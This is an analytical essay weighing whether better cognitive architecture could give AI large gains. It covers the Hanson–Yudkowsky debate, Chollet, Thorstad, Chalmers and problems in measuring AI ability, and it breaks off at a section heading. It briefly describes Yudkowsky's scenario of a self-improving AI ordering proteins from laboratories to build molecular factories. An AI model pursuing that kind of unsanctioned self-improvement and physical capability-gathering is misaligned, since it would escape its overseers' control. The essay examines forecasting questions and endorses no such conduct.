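# Are There Large Gains from Better Cognitive Architecture? What the Evidence Shows

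## What a large or small gain from better cognitive architecture would mean

A cognitive architecture is the general design by which a mind or an AI system thinks and learns, including how it stores information, searches for answers, checks them and changes itself after a mistake. It is separate from what the system knows and how much physical machinery it has to think with. People today know far more than people did ten thousand years ago and have much better tools, but their brains work in much the same way. AI developers, by contrast, redesign their systems every few months.

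Forecasters disagree widely about how much better cognitive architecture can achieve. The economist Robin Hanson expects new architectural ideas to add little to the gains from knowledge and computing power, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, thinks very powerful ones remain undiscovered. The answer affects how fast AI might advance once AI systems design their successors. If large gains from architecture exist, those systems could improve a great deal without new data or computer chips, but otherwise they would have to keep accumulating knowledge and hardware.

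People have looked for evidence in human evolution, differences between individuals, the history of tools and cheap computing, progress in AI algorithms, and tasks where machines already beat humans. But much of the dispute arises before anyone considers this evidence, because people who call the gains "small" can mean quite different things.

### Architecture, content and hardware

Hanson distinguished architecture from mental content in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, written after a live debate with Yudkowsky. On his account, architectural insights are about thinking in general, while mental content is the specific knowledge and skills a mind learns about particular topics. Hardware is the physical equipment, whether neurons or chips.

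Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but memory athletes train until they can repeat hundreds. They have gained content, a set of practised tricks for encoding digits, which does not make them noticeably better at following a long legal argument. Someone whose neurons fired faster would have better hardware. Someone who could hold seventy items of any kind in mind at once, whether digits, chess moves or the steps of a proof, would have a different architecture. Nobody like that exists, which is one reason the value of such a change is hard to estimate from people.

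In AI, for example, developers can add content to a language model (a system trained to predict the next piece of a text) by training it on medical textbooks, or add hardware by running it on more chips. If they instead get the model to work through problems in written steps before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, they change its architecture in the sense meant here, because the change affects how it deals with medicine, law and arithmetic alike. Machine-learning engineers use the word more narrowly, for the structure of a neural network. The broad sense also includes how the network learns and uses what it has learned.

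The line between architecture and content is not always clear. One could call step-by-step reasoning a skill, and therefore content. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says GPT-4 could already use such reasoning productively and that later training drew the ability out, which fits both readings. The most workable rule is to ask whether a change helps across nearly all subjects or only in the one where it was learned.

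In his post, Hanson also excludes from architecture the advantages that silicon and easily edited code have over brains, reasoning that every competing AI team has them. That makes sense for predicting which team will win, but less sense for estimating how much better than a human brain a machine could be.

### Absolute and relative gains

These two questions concern different quantities. An absolute gain is how much a better architecture increases what a system can do, or its output for given resources. A relative gain is that increase compared with the gains from other sources, such as hardware and content, or with rivals' gains.

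Architecture's share of AI progress does not determine how large the gain from better architecture is. Suppose an AI system becomes 10,000 times more productive over some period, with hardware accounting for a factor of 100, content for a factor of 10 and architecture for a factor of 10. Since the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which gives architecture a quarter. Without the better architecture, though, the system would have a tenth of its output. If the factors were instead a million from hardware, a thousand from content and a thousand from architecture, architecture's share would still be a quarter, but its absolute gain would be a thousandfold instead of tenfold.

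The absolute size of a gain also differs from the advantage it gives over rivals. An improvement that every firm copies within a week might raise the whole industry's output enormously and give no firm an edge. In a contest where the winner takes nearly everything, a slight increase in ability can be extremely valuable. Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 debate was about relative advantage, specifically whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a much larger fraction of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Someone could side with Hanson on that and still expect huge absolute gains from architecture.

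The size of individual steps is misleading in a similar way, because many small improvements can produce a large gain without any one of them looking like a breakthrough. If researchers find a hundred improvements that each make a system 5% better, and the improvements multiply, the system ends up about 130 times better (1.05^100). It is only 1.6 times better after ten steps and about 11 times better after fifty.

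This calculation assumes that every step gives the same percentage gain, but later steps may give less. Suppose that each improvement is 2% smaller than the one before, so that the first adds 5%, the next 4.9% and so on. A hundred of them then give about an 8.5-fold gain, instead of the 130-fold gain from a hundred steps of 5%, and even an unlimited number would give no more than about 12-fold. Such a decline would be hard to notice from one step to the next. So finding that progress in a field consists of small steps doesn't show how large the total gain could be, which depends on how many steps there are and how quickly they shrink.

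### Three claims that the gains are small

With these quantities in hand, the idea that architecture offers only small gains breaks up into three claims.

Hanson's main claim, the share claim, is that architecture contributes little to gains compared with content and hardware.

The ceiling claim is that human thinking has little headroom, which is the distance between present ability and the best possible. If the claim is true, a better cognitive architecture would help very little.

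According to the conversion claim, thinking might improve a lot without raising real-world output much, because other things limit output. If thinking takes up half the time on each laboratory project and experiments take up the rest, scientists who think ten times faster will finish projects only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thought would only double their pace.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others, and it can even count against them. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI tools speed up engineers at an AI company by about 1.6 times, but speed up AI progress by only 1.15 or 1.2 times. The second figure is smaller because engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms (computing for experiments is another), and better algorithms are one component of progress. This supports the conversion claim, and a believer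 in small gains could reasonably cite it. But the same passage credits algorithms with a majority of AI progress, perhaps 60% or 80%, which undercuts the share claim, since algorithms are the nearest thing to architecture for which anybody has such figures.

The ceiling claim and the share claim can also be true or false independently. If the computing power behind AI has grown a millionfold and designs have improved a thousandfold, architecture accounts for the smaller share of the gains, but that is no sign of a ceiling. Humans might be close to the best possible thinkers even if architecture accounts for nearly all of the difference between them and other apes. An AI system that is still well below human level at some task has room to improve whether or not the ceiling claim is true of people.

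Evidence that much better thinking adds little to output has to come from a case in which thinking became much better. That case is also mild evidence that large improvements in thinking are possible, which makes it awkward to hold the conversion and ceiling claims together.

Even if most advances in AI came when computers got cheaper, it does not follow that a well-designed AI would not think much better than we do. It is easy to miss that the share of past progress due to cheaper computers is different from the limit on what better design could achieve.

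### When an observation favours a claim

An observation E favours a claim A over its rival B if and only if E is more likely when A is true than when B is true. Fitting A isn't enough, because E may fit B just as well. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities, P(E given A) / P(E given B). Someone who starts with even odds between A and B and sees something three times as likely under A should end up at three to one in favour of A.

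Someone who expects a small total gain would predict with confidence, say 90%, that most improvements in a field are small, but so would someone who expects a 130-fold gain built from 5% steps. Because both would predict it with the same confidence, the likelihood ratio is one, and the observation that most improvements are small should not move anyone toward either view, however often people repeat it.

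Under this test, a finding that seems to favour small gains can turn out to favour large ones. Suppose that an AI company's researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every year for five years, which is a 32-fold gain, while the company's stock of chips grows 100-fold. Hardware contributed more, which supports the claim that better design accounts for the smaller share of progress. But the record is also evidence that the absolute gains from better design are large, because someone who expected them to be small would hardly have predicted a 32-fold gain. If the chance of such a run was one in ten on the small-gain view and one in two on the large-gain view, the record favours large absolute gains by five to one. These probabilities are made up, and the debate should be about what the real ones are.

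A second observation also adds almost nothing to the first if the same faulty process produced both. This matters a good deal for AI, where several popular measures share a weakness.

### Why ability is hard to size

Even if everyone agreed on the definitions and the test, they would still have to judge how large a given gain was, and nobody has a good scale for measuring thinking ability.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, so it can show which of two systems is better but not by how much. Describing a gain as large or small requires at least an interval scale, which has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. Describing a gain as tenfold requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. For example, 20 kelvin is twice 10 kelvin, but a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

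In August 2026, Gregory Lewis, with support from the research organisation Forethought, argued that every common measure of AI ability ranks systems roughly correctly but can't be trusted to show how large the differences between them are. His reason is that measurement depends on two links, one between the number and the thing measured, and another between the thing measured and what people care about. The ranking can be right even when these links are loose, but the sizes of the differences are reliable only when both are very tight. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be silly to conclude that they are 50% better.

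Lewis considered each measure separately. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, have minimum and maximum scores, and between them a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rest on a ratio scale, but that scale measures winning. In the underlying model, each player has a strength, and doubling it doubles the odds of beating any opponent. The best chess engines now never lose to a human, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess, since much of their record comes from never making a clear mistake. Most useful work isn't a contest, and a model that beats another on a coding benchmark 999 times out of 1,000 need not be a thousand times better at coding.

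Capability indexes combine many benchmarks into one number, somewhat as IQ does with mental tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is an S-shaped function of a × (C − D), close to zero when a model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty and close to 100% when it is far above. They then find the values of C, D and a that best fit an incomplete table of scores, which covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in the original version.

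However, the size of each step depends on the assumed S-curve. With the usual logistic curve, the step from a score of 88% to 99% is about 1.3 times as large as the step from 50% to 88%. With a curve based on the normal distribution, which looks almost the same, the two steps are about equal. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the broad trend. He worries more about the choice of benchmarks, because designers aim them at whatever current models can almost do, so the measure changes as the models improve. Ho and colleagues themselves call the single-number assumption over-simplified and note that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks.

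An example from economics shows that estimated sizes can change a lot even when rankings barely do. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for model quality. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for possible contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The old and new rankings of the models agreed at 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of roughly 1.6 each year, which is large compared with the 0.73 log points a year by which Zhu found quality-adjusted prices falling.

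Time horizons look more concrete. The research group METR tests AI models on software tasks and measures each task's length by how long a human programmer needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The uncertainty range for the last estimate was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

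Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Hours have a true zero and true multiples, but Lewis pointed out that if we use them to measure ability, this single update added more than the whole previous history of AI. Measured in doublings, the update was worth about 1.3, compared with about 9.2 from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, analysts at Epoch AI prefer the logarithm because it puts progress on an approximately linear scale. That choice is sensible, but it isn't the only one possible. Lewis argues for it on the grounds that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty for them, so steady gains in ability would show up as exponential gains in hours.

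The weakness these measures share bears on whether AI progress sped up in 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that growth in the top ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024, and noted a similar acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons that October. Lewis suggests that both accelerations may reflect a change in the tests. Around that time, benchmark designers turned to mathematics, coding and problems with many steps, just as models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived, and the newer tests separate those models more sharply than the older tests would. METR's suite likewise combines a set of short tasks with a set of longer ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. If his explanation is right, the second acceleration was likely whether or not progress sped up, and it should count for little as corroboration.

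He advises arguing specific questions in their own units and thinks economic measures are perhaps the least bad summary. Architecture gains can also be measured in another unit with a true zero, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computing the old method would need to match the new one.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Prediction loss ought to be the most reliable measure of all, and in November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's own record of it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Log-perplexity is the average, over a long text, of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Pachocki put GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He wrote that at about 0.76, an OpenAI model began to produce groundbreaking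 results on open problems in mathematics, including some that he and his colleagues had thought about for years.

The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is a 16% reduction. If the logarithm is natural, as usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% to about 47%, a factor of 1.16. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that factor compounds, so the later model gives the true text about 3.3 million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. These figures all describe the same improvement, and choosing among them can make the gain look small or large. None of them measures the distance between a good conversational assistant and a solver of open problems.

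The mathematical results do not settle how large the gain is either. A proof is either correct or not, so a modest gain in ability could let a model solve many problems that were just out of reach. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value of the loss.

He also listed reasons for caution. The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, which *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan Times) describes as a fixed snapshot held out of training. Developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code, so part of the improvement might come from the content of the training data. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) offers some reassurance. It compares loss with ECI scores for 19 open-weight models and finds that it makes little difference whether loss is calculated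 on code, web text or a mixture of other material.

Another caveat is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have covered 16% of the distance to the floor if the floor were zero, and nearly half if it were 0.6. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller falls in loss will go with larger leaps in intelligence.

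Most awkwardly, the figure leaves out gains from reasoning. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Loss describes only the result of pretraining, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, emphasised in his reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reported the comparison that he drew between loss and the version of the ECI that Anthropic uses internally:

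| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores, and GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but the second-lowest score, so loss doesn't even rank these models in order of score. The table is also a small piece of evidence about architecture, because o1 and o3, which were trained to reason in steps, scored 15.5 and 22 points higher on the index than GPT-4o with hardly any change in how well the underlying model predicts text.

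Ivanov found that the ECI score at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year among his 19 models. That is 52% of the rate at which the best public-weight models were improving overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, about half of the improvement does not show up as better prediction. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to the leading private models, and the 52% is a ratio of index points, so it has the problems Lewis found with those.

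Pachocki's record shows loss falling especially steeply in 2026. He attributes this mostly to the results of long-term research and to investments in computing, and less to automation of the research. Long-term research belongs largely to architecture and computing belongs to hardware, but the record does not separate their effects, and he did not say how much each contributed.

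## The case that the gains are small

In his 2011 summary on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that superintelligences will exist, but that their abilities will come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with general architectural innovations as "minor additions". He has defended versions of this share claim since 2008.

Hanson was answering a particular scenario, in which a research team discovers a powerful insight about thinking in general and builds an AI around it. That AI then looks for further insights more efficiently than all the rival teams put together, restructures itself around each one, and after a few weeks knows more than the rest of the world. This requires architectural insights to be powerful and also, in his word, "chunky", so that one team can hold a decisive one that nobody else has. Most of his reasons are therefore about how big single insights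 are and how often they turn up.

### Small innovations and old ideas

Hanson's broadest reason for expecting small gains comes from research on innovation, which he reads as showing that most value comes from many small improvements. Ideas that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer, and they usually need many small supporting inventions before they produce much value. An insight into thinking in general would apply to about the widest possible range of tasks, so he expects such insights to be very rare.

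His favourite illustration is Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson says Engelbart foresaw what good computer tools would look like long before others did, but his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because effective tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

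Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years, also appeals to the field's history. He reports the lore among older researchers that new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones. By 2016 he had added, in his book *The Age of Em*, that new proposals were increasingly rare and that high-level architecture had "only mattered modestly" in sixty years of AI research (the passage is reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, 2016). But I expect rearrangements to look unoriginal to a veteran whether or not they work well. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also combined parts that researchers already had.

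His remaining reason from AI history is that most successes come when computers become cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. In 2011 he described Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as a triumph of integrating many small contributions. But if an idea sits unused for ten years until chips get cheap enough, its eventual success depends on both, so it is arbitrary to give the chips most of the credit because they came last.

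### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson drew one piece of evidence from his opponent, Yudkowsky, who had written that Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat's earlier program, AM, used a fixed set of heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next) to look for interesting mathematical ideas. It found some promising ones and then stalled. Eurisko could also revise its heuristics, and it won war-game tournaments with unconventional tactics, but it eventually stalled too.

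Lenat concluded that architecture was overrated and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. So in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Ramanathan Guha and Lenat wrote in 1993 that sooner or later "someone has to bite the Content bullet". Hanson quoted them in a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias and thought the view reasonable. He argued that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it.

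Eurisko had little knowledge, but its architecture may also have been poor. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a large space of possibilities. Either problem would probably have made it stall, so the stall hardly favours one explanation over the other.

Cyc was the better test, and it went badly for Lenat's side. Forty years of work did not produce a generally intelligent system. In 1995 Lenat thought Cyc would soon be able to support language understanding and machine learning, and he had very high hopes for the next ten years. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

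Hanson had also said, in the discussion of his 2008 post, that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. The reverse happened. Language models learned from enormous amounts of ordinary writing, without anyone first coding common sense by hand. Lenat was right that a capable system would need to know a great deal. But a general method of learning from text, run on a lot of hardware, made that content usable, and such a method is architecture in the sense used here.

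### No single place to improve

Hanson made what I think is his most interesting argument in 2014, in a response on Overcoming Bias to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. "Intelligence", he wrote, is just a name for doing well on average across many mental tasks. Evolution has filled the brain with useful modules, and most tasks draw on many of them, so "there's no one place to improve" intelligence. A system that was much better at innovating across the board would need much better versions of thousands of modules, which is more than a single project could produce.

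If a task uses twenty modules that each take a twentieth of the time, making one of them instantaneous would speed the task up by only about 5%. Hanson compares people who expect one team to invent superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it. He similarly argues that most of the value of tools lies in the more specific ones, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

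The obvious objection is that if one learning process produces all the modules, a better learning process could improve them all together. Hanson anticipated this and replied that being much better at learning would itself mean being much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. That might be true, but it is close to restating the claim in dispute, and he gave little evidence for it beyond his experience as a researcher.

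In that experience, Hanson never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference "relative to other reasonable architecture choices". He was comparing designs that competent people considered reasonable at the same time. Such designs can perform about equally well even when all of them are much better than the reasonable designs of twenty years earlier. His observation is relevant to whether one team could pull ahead of its rivals, but it can't show how much the whole field might improve.

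### How Hanson's view moved

In 2011 Hanson gave new architecture "only small credit" for recent successes. He gave it more in *Foom Update* (May 2022), written after large neural networks had begun to perform well on a wide range of tasks. He wrote that the new systems suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously a larger one than in most earlier AI. He was no more worried than before about "foom", a sudden local explosion in an AI's abilities, because the systems did basically no self-improvement and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best.

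He went further in *AI Architecture*, a post written after language models had become the leading systems. He said that architecture gains had plausibly made "a substantial contribution" to performance, and that algorithm gains in general had been similar in size to hardware gains. He still ranked architecture below hardware because it is only one part of algorithms.

He based this partly on AI developers' habit of starting over with new architectures instead of building on old systems, which suggests that they find new designs worth the trouble. In 2008 he had reported Lenat's complaint that this habit was a sign of researchers neglecting content. His later interpretation seems better to me, since developers with money at stake would not keep discarding working systems for trivial gains.

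Ranking architecture below hardware also depends on a narrow definition of architecture. Hanson lists it separately from parameter settings, data and hand-made software. A broader definition of cognitive architecture includes how a system learns, so many algorithm gains that he leaves out, such as better training methods, would count as architecture, and its contribution would come closer to that of hardware.

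The remaining claim about shares is fairly modest. Architecture has mattered substantially, but probably less than hardware. This doesn't settle how large the absolute gain from architecture is, and Hanson's later posts don't rule out a very large one.

Hanson's claim that single steps are small also leaves open how large the total gain could be, and he expects it to be huge. He granted in a 2014 post that smarter machines may greatly increase economic growth. In 2023, as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the world economy will likely enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years as it does now. An economy that doubled every four months would grow a thousandfold in a little over three years. Hanson thinks most of the gains would come from sources other than architecture and that many firms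 would share in the change.

### Chollet's upper bound

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network software, has made both of the other small-gain claims at different times. His 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* mainly makes the conversion claim. It argues that "our environment, not our brain" currently limits our intelligence. In Chollet's example, someone born ten thousand years ago with great potential would have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and been able to do little with a talent that might flourish today. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

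He also argued that self-improving systems are common and never explode. Better robots make better robots, and empires use their conquests to conquer more, but other parts of the system become bottlenecks, so growth is linear or levels off. His main example was science. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that as knowledge accumulates, researchers must train for longer and specialise more narrowly. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent pace of science, which he blamed on human bureaucracies, but he thought a graph of world GDP refuted the general claim about self-improving systems.

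On this version, thinking could improve a lot, but better thinking wouldn't achieve much on its own. In March 2026 Chollet made the ceiling claim instead, in a series of posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion. He wrote that people wrongly picture intelligence as an unbounded quantity like height, when it is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, whereas the conversion claim is about turning thinking into real-world output. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which at some point brings only marginal improvement. He thinks smart humans are close to the bound, though not quite at it.

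A biased coin, which Yudkowsky used as an example for another purpose in his reply, illustrates the idea. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from experience, starts with no knowledge of the bias. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. Over a thousand flips, its total prediction loss is only about half a percent higher than that of a predictor who knew the bias from the start. No mind could beat that predictor on average, because the rest is chance, so on a problem like this a very simple learner is already close to the best possible.

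The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many important problems are like this, with a high "irreducible error" that people have nearly reached. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. The coin is one such problem, but we need evidence to know how many real problems resemble it.

Chollet's ceiling on intelligence also leaves out several advantages of machines. He grants that they will have greater processing speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he counts these as separate from intelligence and thinks people can mostly get them from external tools. Speed is a matter of hardware, but a mind that could hold a whole proof in view at once would differ from ours in architecture, and a notebook is a poor substitute for that. So one could accept his bound on intelligence and still expect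 large gains from a better cognitive architecture.

Noahpinion, which suggested a similar ceiling a year earlier, also argues that it wouldn't keep output down. Firms can copy AI systems as fast as they can build data centres, and those systems may be able to use patterns too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. On that view, the ceiling claim could be true and the conversion claim false.

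### Thorstad's diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. His argument is mainly about speed. Such a rise would take a long period of accelerating growth, and he thinks defenders of the idea haven't given nearly enough evidence to expect one.

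Thorstad's central argument is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because easy problems run out no matter who works on them.

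I think the chip example counts against the claim that the absolute gains are small. By Thorstad's figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, and the eighteenfold fall in research productivity happened during that rise. Anyone who had inferred from the falling productivity that chips had little room to improve would have been badly wrong. Thorstad does not make that inference. He notes that many models favourable to an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns, so the disagreement is over how quickly returns fall compared with how quickly research effort grows.

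He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process of self-improvement, which applies the conversion claim to AI research. He raises the ceiling claim only as a possibility. Researchers have worked on search and neural networks for a very long time, and their designs may already be "in sight of the best-achievable performance", which would leave little room for improvement. But designers still had room when the article came out in May 2024, because OpenAI's o1, which appeared that September, scored far above GPT-4o with hardly any change in pretraining loss.

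Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in performance. But the measure for chess and Go was Elo, a logarithm of playing strength. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain of 40 points a year raises those odds by about 26% each year, which is exponential growth. Lewis's warning about scales applies to both measures, since nobody has shown that either the rating or the strength behind it measures intelligence.

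Thorstad also sets a very high standard for an intelligence explosion. He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and he thinks such exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. He also allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Someone could therefore accept his whole case against the singularity and still expect AI to become a thousand times more capable within a generation.

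## The case that the gains are large

People who expect large gains from cognitive architecture usually start from the fact that a better thinker could look for a still better way to think. Most technologies, such as drugs, play no part in their own improvement.

### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good was one of the first to make the argument. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The best-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could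 design better machines than any human could. Since humans designed it, it could design a machine better than itself.

Good expected this process to produce new architecture. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that people would probably make it in their own image. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

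His argument gives a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but doesn't show by how much. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) addressed this gap in *The Singularity*. He calls the first AI more intelligent than its creator AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in their intelligence δ. In his argument, each system then builds a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, until the chain reaches an AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

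Suppose that δ is a ratio and that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no number of generations would raise intelligence more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers himself gives halving gains as an example of how the thesis might fail.

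Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Turing's work led to the computer while the average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is weak evidence for proportionality, because many other people contributed to the computer. Whoever reaches an invention first also gets most of the credit, so a slight edge could produce the same contrast. Thorstad thinks Chalmers's defence fails to overcome the case for scepticism, which he bases largely on ideas getting harder to find.

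Chalmers also saw the problem of scales that Lewis later raised about AI benchmarks. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm, so he limits it to measures that fit ordinary intuitions. He also doesn't need a general measure, as long as some particular capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself and the abilities people care about rise with it.

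### The multiplication factor

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how strong the feedback would have to be. He borrowed the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron in a pile of uranium. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of such a pile. While k was below one, the neutron level rose at each step and then levelled off. Once k passed one, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

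For minds, k is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further a mind improves when it uses an improvement to work on itself. Yudkowsky describes three cases.

If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle." Suppose most problems take exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so that an AI that invests work w in itself gets back log(w). If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is to base 10, the first return is 3. Adding that to the investment raises the return to log(1,003), or about 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. Engineers in this world might build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only a little more than one, and few would be worth their cost.

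If k is slightly above one, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy already grows roughly exponentially as people reinvest their discoveries. AIs would take over a growing part of the thinking, and the economy might start doubling in anywhere from a month to a year, but no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.

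If k is far above one and returns come quickly, the result is the "intelligence explosion" that Yudkowsky expects. Some investments, such as a chip factory, take years to pay off, which would slow the growth. Fermi's reaction grew slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late. Had k been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software, or rents computers that already exist, could reinvest its gains without waiting for new factories.

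The total gain can be large without an explosion, because k describes feedback. When k is below one, an initial improvement of 1 grows to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k). The total is twice the initial improvement at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. When k is above one, growth still stops when the headroom runs out. The absolute gains in the combustion case are also enormous.

Yudkowsky also predicted that a self-improving AI would either stall without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with perhaps only a narrow range in between. AI tools already speed up AI progress modestly, but this has not led to rapid growth so far. This doesn't contradict him, because people still do much of the work, but it makes a long period of partial feedback easier to imagine.

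In his explosion scenario, the AI learns to predict the structures of proteins, emails designs to laboratories that make them to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, but no such factories followed. AlphaFold is a specialised program, so this is a poor test of what a general superintelligence could do. It still mildly supports the conversion claim, because solving a major cognitive problem turned out to be one step among many.

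### Human error and headroom

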